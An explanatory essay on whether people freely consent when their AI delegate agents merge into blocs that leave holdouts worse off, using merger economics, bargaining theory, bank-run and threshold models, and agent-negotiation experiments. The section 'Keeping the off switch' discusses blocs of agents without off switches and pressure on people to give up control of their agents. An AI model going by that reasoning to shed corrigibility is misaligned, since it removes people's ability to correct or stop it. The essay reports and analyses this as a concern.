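# Is consent to merging AI agents voluntary when those who refuse are left behind?

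## What would people agree to if their AI agents merged?

An AI agent is a computer program that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. Today, most run on large language models. They search, write messages, compare offers and pay. An agent that negotiates and acts for one person is a delegate, and that person is its principal, the legal term for a person someone else acts for. Delegates do work that people used to give to brokers, lawyers and union officers.

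Delegates could bargain with each other much as their principals do now. They could also merge into one agent that pursues the interests of all their principals, giving each person's interests a certain weight. The merged agent and the people it acts for make up a bloc. A person who refuses to let their delegate merge, whether out of distrust, principle or hope of better terms, is a holdout. A holdout's outside option is what they get by refusing, and it can change as more people join. Refusing may do them almost no harm while the bloc is small, but a great deal once it includes most of their customers, suppliers and employers.

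So a person might dislike a merger but agree to it because others have, without anyone threatening them. Whether that agreement is voluntary depends partly on what they are agreeing to.

### From two agents to one

Wei Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, a short message to a mailing list, compared two ways for companies to cooperate. If they trade, they pay for haggling, for enforcing contracts, and for the deals they miss because each knows things the other does not. If they merge, they avoid some of these costs but take on agency costs, because the people who run the joint company have their own goals and the owners must keep paying to keep them in line. Dai argued that two AIs could merge without agency costs. They would agree on weights, build a third AI that tries to maximise the weighted average of their two objectives, and transfer all their information and physical assets to it. Each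 would have to check the new AI once, during construction, which Dai thought much easier than finding out what code an existing AI is running.

If that is right, he wrote, it may be that any society of AIs "will voluntarily merge into a singleton", a single agent that controls everything. He also described a variant without a successor, in which each AI rewrites itself to pursue the common objective and a trusted third party checks the change. This version might stop at two blocs, because no third party would remain to check the final merger. A principal would find this variant harder to notice, since their delegate would stay on their phone under its old name while working for the bloc.

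Dai was writing about AIs with goals of their own. When the AIs are delegates, the software merges, but the principal consents and lives with the result. Dai also uses "voluntarily" to mean only that each party expects to do at least as well by merging as by staying out.

The usual argument for having a merged agent maximise a weighted average of its principals' utilities, the numbers that represent how much each of them values an outcome, is a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi. Critch and Russell's *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) starts from this theorem. An arrangement is Pareto-optimal if nobody can gain from changing it without somebody else losing. According to the theorem, when the principals hold the same beliefs about what each policy would lead to, an agent that serves them Pareto-optimally maximises some fixed weighted sum of their utilities. The theorem does not determine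 the weights. Every point on the Pareto frontier, the set of Pareto-optimal outcomes, matches some set of weights, including points at which one party gets nearly everything (*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, 2023). The weights therefore determine who gets what, and *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) is based on the expectation that people who build a machine together will bargain over "how much" it prioritises each of them.

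### Ana's workshop and Ben's orchard

In an invented example, Ana has $50,000 to set up a workshop and Ben has $50,000 to plant an orchard. Each values their own project at the square root of the money spent on it, in thousands of dollars, so the first dollars add more value than later ones. If the two deal at arm's length, each loses $14,000 to lawyers and duplicate equipment and puts the other $36,000 into their project, which is worth 6 to them. If their AI agents merge, they avoid those losses and the merged agent has $100,000 to divide.

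Let *w* be the weight on Ana's interests and 1 − *w* the weight on Ben's. The successor gives the workshop the amount *x* that maximises

*w*√*x* + (1 − *w*)√(100 − *x*),

and at the best split √*x* / √(100 − *x*) = *w* / (1 − *w*). The values of the two projects stand in the same ratio as the weights.

| Ben's weight | Workshop | Orchard | Ben, against $36,000 on his own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | $50,000 | $50,000 | better |
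| 3/7 | $64,000 | $36,000 | the same |
| 0.40 | $69,200 | $30,800 | worse |
| 0.35 | $77,500 | $22,500 | worse |
| 1/3 | $80,000 | $20,000 | worse |

Any weight for Ben between 3/7 and 4/7 leaves both of them better off than they were apart, so within that range they are only bargaining over how to split the gain. Now suppose that Ana's delegate has already merged with those of the local nursery, the bank and most of the fruit buyers, and that Ben, as an outsider, gets worse terms from all of them. Alone he can now manage an orchard of only $20,000. If the successor would still have the same $100,000 to divide, a weight of 0.35 would get him $22,500, which is better than refusing. In Dai's sense Ben merges voluntarily, even though he gets $13,500 less than he could count on before anybody merged.

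Even "equal weights" would not tell Ben how the money would be split. Utilities have no natural unit, so someone has to put them on a common scale before adding them up. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* does this by shifting and scaling each person's utility function. If the builders measure Ben's satisfaction in units half as large, all his numbers double, and equal weights now send $80,000 to the orchard. Ana would then get a fifth of the money, even though the wording she agreed to had not changed.

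The example also makes it easier to satisfy both sides because each project has diminishing returns. If every thousand dollars spent on a project were worth the same to its owner, any weight above one half would send the entire $100,000 to one project. Dai (2008) later described a harder case in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*. One AI scores 1 if at least 60 per cent of the universe becomes paperclips and 0 otherwise, and another AI has the same goal for staples. Both could lose, for instance by fighting a ruinous war, so they have something to gain from cooperating. But a successor that maximises the sum of their scores will pursue whichever goal is even slightly more likely to succeed, which gives the other AI no reason to merge. Tossing a coin to choose the goal would give each AI close to a half chance, but it wouldn't raise the expected sum, so the AIs would have to write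 the toss into the deal beforehand.

People who disagree about facts may prefer terms that make their influence depend on whose beliefs prove more accurate. Critch and Russell imagine a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. An even split is worth 20 to each. Giving Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green is worth 27 to each by their own estimates, so both prefer that rule. An agent that gives fixed weights to Alice's and Bob's interests cannot follow it. Critch and Russell prove that in a Pareto-optimal arrangement the weights shift over time towards the principal whose beliefs better predicted what the agent observed. A person who joined on such terms would be betting on their beliefs as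 well as contributing their assets, and could later lose most of their weight without anyone breaking the agreement.

Averaging the AIs' beliefs instead can make both expect to lose by merging. In Dai's second example, two AIs find a locked safe, and each is 90 per cent sure of a different combination. A try costs a dollar, the contents are worth 3 units of utility, and the dollar spent elsewhere is worth 2. On its own, each AI expects 2.7 from trying its combination. A successor with averaged beliefs would give each combination 45 per cent, expect only 1.35 from a try, and leave the safe shut. Both AIs foresee this, so they don't agree to merge.

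### Why a merger is hard to leave

After a trade, both sides still have their AI agents and whatever property they did not sell. Allies act together for a purpose and can leave. Seb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind and wrote in a personal capacity, describes an alliance of agents in a hopeful essay, *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025). In his example, a developer wants to put up an ugly building on a residential street, and the homeowners pool their agents in a "bargaining club". Each owner privately enters the lowest sum they would accept, and software turns the entries into one take-it-or-leave-it price. The owners bargain as a unit and keep their houses.

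If Ben had merged, no agent would be working for him alone any more. The successor would hold his $50,000 and, because it would maximise a weighted sum, would release money only if that raised the sum. Letting Ben leave would usually lower it, since whatever he took with him would stop serving the other members. Merging attracted Dai because it replaces endless supervision with one check during construction, but a member who wants to leave three years later needs that supervision.

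The builders could write a right of exit into the successor, but they would have to keep each member's assets separable and find someone to enforce the clause, and some of the old costs would come back. Dai raised a related difficulty in a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019). A corrigible AI, one that allows a human to shut it down or change how it works, seems unable to merge with an AI that is not corrigible, or is corrigible in a different way. Dai worried that safe designs would therefore lose out to others. A principal who insists on keeping the power to correct her agent may also become a holdout without having turned down any particular bloc.

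### What exists now

Nobody has yet merged personal delegates in this way, but the delegates themselves now exist in experiments and, more recently, in shops. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic interviewed 69 of its employees about what they would buy and sell, then let copies of its Claude model trade for them without checking back for approval. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in the run that counted, and the employees then exchanged the actual goods. Anthropic does not think anyone should deploy agents this way in the real world. In a sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents traded books for staff in six offices after a chat of about five minutes. An agent agreed with its person about which of two books was better 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. That is accurate enough for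 choosing a book to read, but a merger would build the same errors into the objective of an agent that holds the person's assets.

Consumers can already get something similar in Muse, a free Meta app that negotiates deals, completes transactions and makes phone calls for its user, according to The Straits Times' *How your AI agent may level the playing field against companies*. But Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that legal frameworks for models that transact on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet". The company is now considering digitally signed documents that would record a user's instructions and the rules the agent must follow, according to NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*, which relays Financial Times reporting.

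Some delegates deliberate instead of haggling. In *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, Low and Duys describe Habermolt, a public platform they opened in 2026. Each agent interviews its user and joins debates on the user's behalf. The agents propose and rank consensus statements, and the top-ranked statement wins. This is closer to merging than a book swap is, because many people's views end up in one output. But users can return and edit what their agent said, and the platform then recomputes the result. Low and Duys found it hard to get people to come back. They also accept that being able to predict a user's preferences does not give an agent the authority to act for that user.

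Krier imagines a whole society using delegates like these. He expects agents to make bargaining so easy that neighbours, drivers and factories can privately negotiate matters that governments now regulate. Ten thousand residents could instantly form a coalition against a polluter. The state would still define rights, enforce contracts and forbid catastrophic risks, and the poor might get vouchers for a decent agent. He grants that the outcome depends on who starts with which rights, and that a poor farmer may sell pollution rights cheaply to a rich factory because the farmer needs cash now.

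Krier's holdouts have bargaining power because the developer needs every homeowner to agree. One owner can hold up the whole project by demanding an absurd price, so Krier wants to charge a fee to owners who persistently ask too much. Ben has little bargaining power, because Ana's bloc can go ahead without him and his refusal does it little harm.

Krier's and Dai's arguments also lead to different conclusions about whether blocs would form at all. Dai's case for merging depends on trade between separate AIs staying costly. If Krier is right that agents will drive those costs towards zero, separate delegates could collect most of the gains, and few people would need to hand over anything. No experiment has compared merging with trade between separate agents. The available evidence suggests that both are some way off. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026)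 describes agents that work well with other agents when they can use them like tools, but struggle when they have to treat them as long-lived peers with their own goals.

### The argument in five steps

The case against counting Ben's agreement as consent runs as follows, with the best reason for doubt after each premise.

1. Blocs of merged delegates will form. (If bargaining becomes almost free, separate delegates can get the same gains without merging.)
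2. Holdouts will be worse off than they were before. (Some blocs may do outsiders good, and then staying out is the better deal.)
3. Many people will therefore join because refusing is not an acceptable option for them. (A reduced outside option can still be a decent one, and some people will join because they like the terms.)
4. Agreement given for that reason is not voluntary. (People take jobs and sell houses because the alternative is worse, and most of us still call those choices their own.)
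5. Involuntary agreement does not authorise the merger. (A patient who agrees to surgery because the alternative is death has still given the surgeon permission.)

The first three premises are predictions that evidence could settle. The last two concern what voluntariness and consent are, so someone could accept every prediction and still reject the conclusion. In the second premise, "worse off than before" is a stronger claim than "worse off than the members". If Ben had kept his $36,000 while people in the bloc rose to $50,000, he would have fallen behind them without losing anything, and the argument as it stands would not cover him. It does cover the case in which other people's merger takes him from $36,000 to $20,000.

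## Are people outside a merged bloc worse off?

The figure for Ben's orchard fell from $36,000 to $20,000 because the example assumed that outsiders get worse terms, which is not always true of mergers. In some standard economic models, those who stay out gain more than those who join, and the members are the ones with reason to complain.

### When staying out pays

Augustin Cournot published the classic model of competition between a few firms in 1838. Each firm chooses how much to produce, taking its rivals' output as given, and total output sets the price. Suppose three identical firms sell something that costs nothing to make, at a price of 12 − *Q*, where *Q* is their total output. Each makes 3 units, the price is 3, and each earns 9. If two of them merge, the two remaining firms each make 4 units, the price is 4, and each earns 16. The merged pair's combined earnings fall from 18 to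 16, while the outsider's rise from 9 to 16.

Salant, Switzer and Reynolds (1980), in *Losses from Merger*, split the loss into two parts. Before the merger, neither of the two firms took into account that its extra units lowered the price the other received. After merging they do, so they cut output. If the outsider went on making 3 units, the merged firm would make 4.5 and earn 20.25, which is 2.25 more than before. But the outsider responds to the smaller supply by making more, which costs the merged firm 4.25. The merged firm can't avoid the loss by going back to 6 units, because the outsider knows that as long as it makes 3, the merged firm does better with 4.5.

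Salant and colleagues assumed a straight-line demand curve and the same constant unit cost for every firm. Under those assumptions, a merger of fewer than 80 per cent of the firms always lowers their combined profit, so two firms always lose by merging if any others remain. A merger of the whole industry always raises combined profit. In the example, each firm would then get 12 if they split the profit equally.

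The third firm would rather stay out and get 16. The other two can foresee this, and they have no reason to merge without it because they would share 16 and get 8 each. So no merger happens, even though all three would be better off merged than separate. Economists call this free riding. It is the opposite of Ben's problem because nobody feels pressure to join, though an organiser who approaches people one at a time may be able to overcome their reluctance.

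The free ride depends on the merged firm being unable to commit to an output. Salant and colleagues note that a merger never loses money if the merged firm takes the outsiders' reactions into account when it sets its output. In the example, the best such output is 6, the outsider then produces 3, and everyone is back at their old profit. A merged AI agent may be better at committing than a board of directors. In the merger Dai described, both sides already check the new agent's design. If outsiders could check it too, they would have more reason to believe it won't cut its output, which would remove most of an outsider's gain.

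A merger can help some people outside the bloc and hurt others, whether they are competitors, customers or suppliers. When two of the three firms merge, the rival firm gains, but customers lose because the price rises from 3 to 4. If all three merge, the price rises to 6.

### One voice instead of two

A similar result holds when people bargain directly. Suppose three people can share a pie, but only if all three agree on how to divide it. If they bargain equally well, each gets a third. If two of them instead let one agent bargain for both, the agent and the third person each get half, which leaves the pair with a quarter each. John Harsanyi pointed this out in 1977, and economists call it the joint-bargaining paradox.

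The example is a case of pure bargaining, in which nobody gets anything unless everybody agrees. Chae and Heidhues, in *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox*, conclude that forming a coalition doesn't benefit its members in pure bargaining but can in other settings. Vidal-Puga (2005), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, reports their explanation that the members give up several "rights to talk" in exchange for one, which strengthens the outsiders.

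Vidal-Puga modeled this. In his model, a person chosen at random proposes a division, and if someone rejects it, the proposer may have to drop out with whatever they can get alone. He applied the model to other economists' example, in which the paradox also appears. With the numbers scaled up to avoid fractions, two people get 109 each and a third gets 280 when all three bargain separately. If the pair bargains as one and has the same chance to make an offer as the third person, the two get 108 each and the outsider gets 282. If the pair is twice as likely to make the offer because it has two members, they get 112 each and the outsider gets 274. So the same merger helps or hurts the outsider depending on whether the chance to make an offer is assigned per agent or per person. Anyone designing a system for AI agents to make each other offers will have to choose between these rules.

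The outsider's share also depends on what the pair may write into its agreement. In an example from Imai's *Coalitional Effect in a Pure Bargaining Problem*, three people divide a dollar. One values money in proportion to the amount. The other two value it at its square root, which makes them more eager to settle. If all three bargain separately, the first gets 1/2 and the others get 1/4 each. If the two eager ones send one of them to bargain for both, they get 1/3 between them, and the outsider's share rises to 2/3. But they can also sign a contract that pays one of them in proportion to the square of what the pair wins. The square cancels the square root, so this person now bargains as hard as the outsider. The partner would accept any offer that this person accepts, so only this person's preferences affect the outcome. When the bargainers are patient, the pair gets 2/3 of the dollar and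 the outsider 1/3. Imai adds that the member who proposes a coalition benefits from it, while the other may do no better than without one.

Merging AI agents probably gives people more room to write contracts that disadvantage outsiders, since the builders specify what the successor pursues. A pair that merged to gain bargaining strength would have good reason to make the successor a stubborn negotiator.

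Imai also remarks that people who expect ganging up to work are usually thinking of cases where the group can manage without the person left out, not of pure bargaining. Suppose any two of the three can bake the pie. Before anybody merges, each might expect a third of it. Once two of them merge, they can bake it themselves and need nothing from the third person. Krier's homeowners are engaged in pure bargaining, but Ben is in the third person's position.

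### Where the harm comes from

Salant and colleagues assumed that merging does not lower costs, but they note that it would if firms had fixed costs or rising unit costs. Such savings can greatly affect the outsider. In the three-firm example, suppose each unit now costs 6 to make and the price is 18 − *Q*. Before the merger the price is 9 and each firm again earns 9. Two firms then merge, which may lower their unit cost. If the third joins later, it gets the same low cost.

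| Merged pair's cost per unit | Price | Pair's profit | Outsider's profit | Most the pair would give the outsider to join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (no saving) | 10 | 16 | 16 | 20 |
| 3 | 9 | 36 | 9 | 20.25 |
| 0 | 8 | 64 | 4 | 17 |

When the merger halves the pair's costs, the outsider still earns 9, though it is now far behind the other two. It would like to join, but not for less than 9. When the costs disappear entirely, the outsider's profit drops to 4. Like Ben, it would then accept 5 to join and be right to think this better than refusing, even though it earned 9 before anyone merged. The pair could afford to offer 17, but it no longer has to offer even 9.

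In this model, the outside firm's profit falls only when the price falls, so every merger that hurts the competitor helps the customers. Most people sell one or two things and buy hundreds. A person who runs a small orchard might lose some income to the bloc and still be better off overall because groceries, loans and repairs are cheaper. Lost income therefore doesn't by itself show that holdouts in general will be worse off.

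Other mechanisms have no such compensation. A merged agent counts its members' interests and gives outsiders no weight, which changes whom it wants to deal with. Suppose the local nursery makes $100 by selling Ben a batch of saplings, and Carla, who grows apples nearby, would lose $150 in sales once Ben's trees bear fruit. If the nursery has its own delegate, the delegate sells to Ben because it doesn't count Carla's losses. If the nursery and Carla share an agent that values each dollar equally, the sale lowers their combined total by $50, so the agent either refuses or asks Ben for at least $50 more. The agent has nothing against Ben, but it now counts Carla's losses and still ignores his. If Ben never plants the trees, people who buy apples lose too.

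How often this happens depends partly on how easily agents can deal with people elsewhere. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect agents to make searching, negotiating and contracting much cheaper, but they expect the results to depend on whether agents work inside one platform or across several. They treat the net effect on welfare as an open empirical question.

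A bloc can also hurt outsiders by reducing the number of independent partners competing to deal with them. Suppose a crate of Ben's apples is worth $10 to a juice maker, $9 to a supermarket and $4 to a farmer who would feed them to pigs. While the three bid against each other, the juice maker has to pay about $9. If the juice maker and the supermarket merge, their agent only has to outbid the farmer, and Ben may get little more than $4. In this example, the merger moves up to $5 a crate from Ben to the bloc without creating any value.

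Large buyers may also raise the prices that small buyers pay. *Buyer Power and the “Waterbed Effect”* (Inderst and Valletti, 2008) presents a model in which a firm that grows pays lower wholesale prices while its competitors pay higher ones. One reason, according to The Conversation's *Who suffers when retailers exercise their market muscle*, is that small shops lose customers to the cheaper large one and then have less bargaining power. But the same article says a supplier that doesn't want to depend on a single large buyer may lower its prices for small shops to keep them in business.

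The evidence for a waterbed effect in real markets is weak. The UK Competition Commission considered the theory in its 2008 investigation of the grocery trade and declined to rely on it for lack of evidence, according to *The Waterbed Effect Doesn't Hold Water*, published by the International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank. *Pouring cold water on the waterbed effect* shows that the effect never harms shoppers in Inderst and Valletti's model. The effect lasts only while the small firm prefers the supplier's terms to walking away, which limits how much more the small firm can pay. Shoppers would be harmed only if the gap were bigger than that limit. *When Does the Waterbed Effect Harm Consumers?* concludes that buyer power also benefits consumers in the other standard models.

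But the critics accept that small rivals pay more in the model, and a holdout who buys from the bloc's suppliers is in the same position. The limit they found also applies to Ben, whose supplier can't raise his price past the point where he would buy elsewhere. How much he is harmed therefore depends on how good his alternatives still are after many others have joined.

Dai raised a slower kind of harm in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*. The economist Robin Hanson had argued that people could live comfortably among far more capable robots as long as the laws that kept peace among the robots also protected human property. Dai replied that AIs that can merge don't need laws among themselves. Something similar could happen with delegates. Companies that now sue each other want courts that work. If they settled everything inside one agent, outsiders like Ben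 would still need the courts, but fewer powerful parties would care whether those courts were quick, cheap or fair.

### Keeping the off switch

Dai didn't explain why a corrigible AI, which a human can shut down or change, couldn't merge with one that isn't corrigible, but the difficulty is easy to see in the case of Ana and Ben.

Suppose Ana and Ben can each stop or redirect their own delegate. If the delegates merge and their successor obeys Ana, she can send all $100,000 to her workshop the next day, so Ben's delegate would be foolish to agree. If the successor obeys neither of them, both lose that control. They could let either person stop the successor but not redirect it, which might work for two people. But if a bloc has a thousand members, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of stopping it in a given month, it would halt in 63 per cent of months.

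A bloc could let a majority of its members, or a committee, decide when to stop it. Humans would still control the bloc as a whole, but Ben would have one vote in a thousand, which is much less control than being able to stop his own agent. The bloc could instead give Ben a right to leave, but that would bring back some of the problems that merging was meant to remove.

A bloc of agents without off switches has none of these problems, and it would take on a risk by admitting a member who kept one. Ben, who insists on being able to switch his agent off, is therefore a different kind of holdout from someone who wants a larger weight. A bloc can win over a person who objects to a weight of 0.35 by offering 0.45, but it would have to change how the whole bloc works to win over Ben. If staying outside leaves people worse off, the harm will fall on cautious people in particular, and some of them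 will give up control to avoid it.

Dai raised this as a concern and wrote that he did not know whether others shared it. The best objection is that a delegate with an off switch can still trade. If Krier is right about how cheap trade will become, a person who can't merge may lose very little, though they would still have to negotiate with a bloc's agent to trade with the bloc.

### Negotiating against a stronger agent

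The bloc's agent will often be the better negotiator, because many people share the cost of running it. Jan Kulveit, a researcher at Charles University, worries about this kind of inequality in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* (2025). He argues that even if everyone had a loyal personal AI, ordinary people would still lose influence, because companies and governments would have AI representatives too and could spend more on running them. Today people do a company's thinking, so a person who takes on a large company may outsmart the employee on the other side. Kulveit would not expect his own cheap model to beat a company's best one running at full power.

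Kulveit also argues that companies would have an advantage even if they only had more agents of the same quality, because those agents could share information and follow one strategy, while personal agents serving people with different aims would struggle to act together. He thinks people will need something like a state that aims to empower its citizens, though he expects personal agents to help at the margin. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that aligning each agent with its own principal is not enough to prevent conflict when the principals' interests diverge.

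Kulveit's argument can count for or against merging, depending on who merges. A bloc of large companies would make Ben's position worse. But if a thousand small growers merge because they can't otherwise stand up to the supermarkets, their bloc remedies the weakness Kulveit describes. Ben could then be worse off outside the growers' bloc than inside it, but still better off than if it had never formed, because the supermarkets would face some resistance.

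Kulveit admits that it isn't clear how much the stronger agent would win by, and that his group cut its experiments on this to almost nothing for lack of money. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) produced some numbers in *The Automated but Risky Game*, in which nine language models haggled over real products, from electronics to houses. Each model played buyer and seller against every other model and against itself. The buyer had one of five budgets, from 20 per cent above the retail price to 20 per cent below the seller's estimated cost, and the two sides had at most 30 rounds to agree.

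One study compared deals in which both sides used a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, with deals in which one side used a weaker model. Sellers using weaker models got 9.5 per cent less on average, and those using the weakest, GPT-3.5, got 14.13 per cent less. Buyers using weaker models paid between 1 and 2 per cent more. The study describes the sellers' shortfall as lost earnings, but its table compares the prices paid. A seller who still has to cover the cost of the goods would lose a much larger share of the profit. Because the average payment was about $1.4 million, expensive products such as houses dominate these figures.

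These comparisons show what a person loses by having a weaker agent than somebody else. Testing the second premise requires comparing what a person gets before and after *other people* improve their agents. Another result from Zhu and colleagues comes close to that. When the buyer always used GPT-3.5, its discount varied by up to 14.9 percentage points depending on the seller's model. When the seller always used GPT-3.5, the discount varied by only 2.6 points depending on the buyer's model. So in this experiment, a shopper who kept the same agent could get a much smaller discount when shops upgraded theirs, while shoppers' upgrades had little effect on a shop that kept its agent.

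Weak agents also made unforced mistakes. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, went over its buyer's budget at a rate of 11.76 per cent, against 1.69 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, and the problem was worse when the budget was small. Some buyers' agents revealed a generous budget early and then agreed to pay more than the retail price. In a separate test with six sizes of Qwen2.5, the larger versions got better deals as both buyers and sellers. These were simulations in which the agents' instructions had little tuning and another AI model estimated the sellers' costs. Newer models may do better.

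In Project Deal, Claude models represented Anthropic employees in a marketplace for their real belongings. Anthropic secretly ran three versions of the market besides the one that counted. In two of the four runs, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, or Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the average price was $20.05. One broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Instructions to negotiate aggressively made no statistically significant difference, so a person with the weaker model could not make up for it that way.

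People with weaker agents mostly didn't notice their disadvantage. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Among the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce. The sample was small, and the participants were volunteers from one company. The agents also chose their own trading partners, which may exaggerate Opus's advantage.

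People who don't notice that they're losing don't feel pressure to join a bloc. A holdout could therefore be worse off (the second premise) without having a reason to join (the third premise). To create that pressure, a bloc would have to tell holdouts what they were missing, and it might have good commercial reasons to do so.

### When the premise holds

Whether a holdout ends up worse off than before depends first on whether the bloc can do without them. If Ben owned the only road to the nursery, he could stay out and charge for access. The outcome also depends on how the members gain. If they hold back supply, a competitor outside can fill the gap and profit. If they cut costs, competitors lose and customers benefit. If they steer business to each other or stop competing to buy what Ben sells, most of their gain may come at the expense of people like him. In that last case, it matters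 a great deal how many buyers, sellers and lenders are still independent. Ben would be better protected by ten separate fruit buyers outside the bloc than by any promise from the merged agent.

Independent partners become scarcer as a bloc grows, so refusing to join can be harmless early on but ruinous later, perhaps after a tipping point at which everyone still outside would do better to join. The second premise, that holdouts end up worse off than before, is therefore false as a claim about all holdouts, but it is plausible for those who have to deal with the bloc, aren't needed by it, and have few other partners. The argument that consent isn't voluntary fails at this step for holdouts who can benefit from the bloc without joining.

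## How can everyone join a bloc that nobody wanted?

Ben faced a bloc that already included the nursery, the bank and most of the fruit buyers. Each of them had also joined at some point, and the earliest would have lost almost nothing by refusing. A small invented society shows how a bloc can grow from no members to include everyone, even if nobody likes the result.

Suppose 100 people each have a delegate that could merge with the others. Let *m* be the number of other people who have joined. Someone who refuses gets 50 − 0.4*m*, in thousands of dollars a year, so each new member costs each person outside the bloc $400 a year. In case A, members gain only a little from one another, and someone who joins gets 30 + 0.1*m*. In case B, merging makes members much more productive, and someone who joins gets 30 + 0.5*m*.

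| Others who have joined | Refusing pays | Joining pays in case A | Joining pays in case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| 20 | 42 | 32 | 40 |
| 40 | 34 | 34 | 50 |
| 60 | 26 | 36 | 60 |
| 80 | 18 | 38 | 70 |
| 99 | 10.4 | 39.9 | 79.5 |

Nobody wants to go first in either case, since a person who joins alone gives up 50 for 30. Joining beats refusing once *m* is above 40 in case A, or above about 22 in case B. Past that point, each new member makes refusing worse and joining better for everyone still outside, so the rest have reason to follow. Both "nobody joins" and "everybody joins" are Nash equilibria, meaning no one can do better by changing only their own choice.

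If nobody merges, each person gets 50. If everybody joins, each person is worse off in case A, with 39.9, and better off in case B, with 79.5. But a person deciding whether to join feels the same kind of pressure in both cases, because her income from refusing falls by the same amount each time someone else joins.

People can all join a bloc that nobody wanted because they don't count what their joining does to others. In case A, someone who joins after 41 others gets $34,100 a year instead of $33,600, a gain of $500. The 41 existing members gain $100 each, but the 58 people still outside lose $400 each, so the net loss to others is $19,100 a year.

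Later joiners do less damage because fewer people remain outside the bloc. Average income in case A is lowest when 60 people have joined, at about $31,900, and every further member raises it. Persuading the remaining 40 to hold out on principle would therefore leave the society poorer overall than if they joined, even though everyone would have been better off if the bloc had never formed.

### Bank runs

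The people in case A need a reason to expect that more than 40 others will join. If they all expect it, they can all join at once, even though nobody has joined yet. In economics, the best-known example of such a self-fulfilling expectation is a bank run, and the standard model comes from Diamond and Dybvig's *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (1983).

*Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007) explains the model with 100 depositors who put in $1 each. Of these, 25 will need their money early, but nobody knows beforehand which ones. The bank buys an asset that returns $1 per dollar invested if the bank sells it early and $2 if it waits. It offers each depositor $1.28 for withdrawing early or about $1.81 for waiting. The depositors dislike risk, so they prefer this to investing on their own and getting either $1 or $2.

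If only the 25 withdraw early, the bank sells $32 of its investment to pay them. The other $68 doubles to $136, which gives the remaining 75 people their $1.81 each, so they have no reason to withdraw early.

But suppose a depositor who could wait expects 60 people to withdraw. The bank would sell $76.80 of its investment, and the remaining $23.20 would grow to $46.40. Shared among 40 people, that is $1.16 each, so she would do better to take $1.28 now. The same is true whenever she expects more than 56.25 per cent of depositors to withdraw. If 79 people try to withdraw, the bank runs out of money. A depositor who expects everyone else to rush to the bank is therefore right to rush there too. If they all do, the bank pays out $100 instead of the $168 it would have paid over the two periods without a run.

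According to Diamond, an unexpected bank run needs a trigger that nearly all depositors see and believe the others see. A newspaper story about the bank's troubles could be enough even if many readers know it is false, because they may expect other readers to act on it. A merger could start in a similar way. If a well-known commentator announced that everyone would soon be in the bloc, a person who thought this was nonsense might still join because she expected her neighbours to believe it.

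The comparison with merging doesn't hold in every case, though. A run in this model always destroys value, as the merger does in case A, but in case B the rush to merge leaves everyone better off. Treating every rush to merge as a bank run therefore assumes that the merger is bad.

The pressure to join a merger also builds differently from the pressure to run on a bank. As Goldstein and Pauzner (2005) point out in *Demand–Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs*, a depositor's incentive to withdraw is strongest when just enough people withdraw to bankrupt the bank. It weakens as more people withdraw, because they compete for the same money. With Diamond's numbers, a depositor who runs gains $1.28 over one who waits when the bank only just fails, but only $1 on average when everyone runs, because some people arrive too late to be paid. In the merger example, the pressure keeps growing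 and is strongest for the last holdout, who gets 10.4 outside and 39.9 inside even in case A.

A merger rush also differs from a bank run because people are trying to get into a shared arrangement, not out of one. A depositor who panicked for no reason can bring her money back the next day, but a member of a bloc may have no agent left that works for her alone. Suppose 30 people in case A join by mistake. Each gets 32.9 and would get 38.4 outside, so they would all leave if they could. If they can't, only 11 more people need to join before everyone else is better off joining too.

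A bank wants a run to stop and can refuse to pay out after a certain number of withdrawals, a policy that Diamond shows would keep the run from starting. But members of the bloc want other agents to keep joining, because they gain from each new member.

### Two nearly identical crowds

Everyone in the 100-person society has the same tipping point, but real people differ, and small differences between them can have large effects. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* lists applause, jaywalking and daylight saving time among the many situations to which the economist Thomas Schelling applied models of this kind. The sociologist Mark Granovetter's version focused on differences between people.

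In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) gives each person a threshold, the number or share of other people who must act before that person does. His main example is a riot, which becomes safer to join as it grows because the police are less likely to catch any one rioter. Imagine 100 people in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 then joins in, which is enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

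If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the instigator still breaks a window, but nobody follows. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, although the crowds differ by one person.

The 100 people deciding whether to merge can behave in the same way. Suppose that refusing is still worth 50 − 0.4*m* and that members still gain 0.1 from every other member, as in case A, but that people now differ in how much they mind merging. Joining alone is worth 50 to the most willing person, 49.5 to the next, and so on, down to 0.5 for the most reluctant. If people join when the two options are equally good, their thresholds exactly match those in Granovetter's first crowd, and all 100 join.

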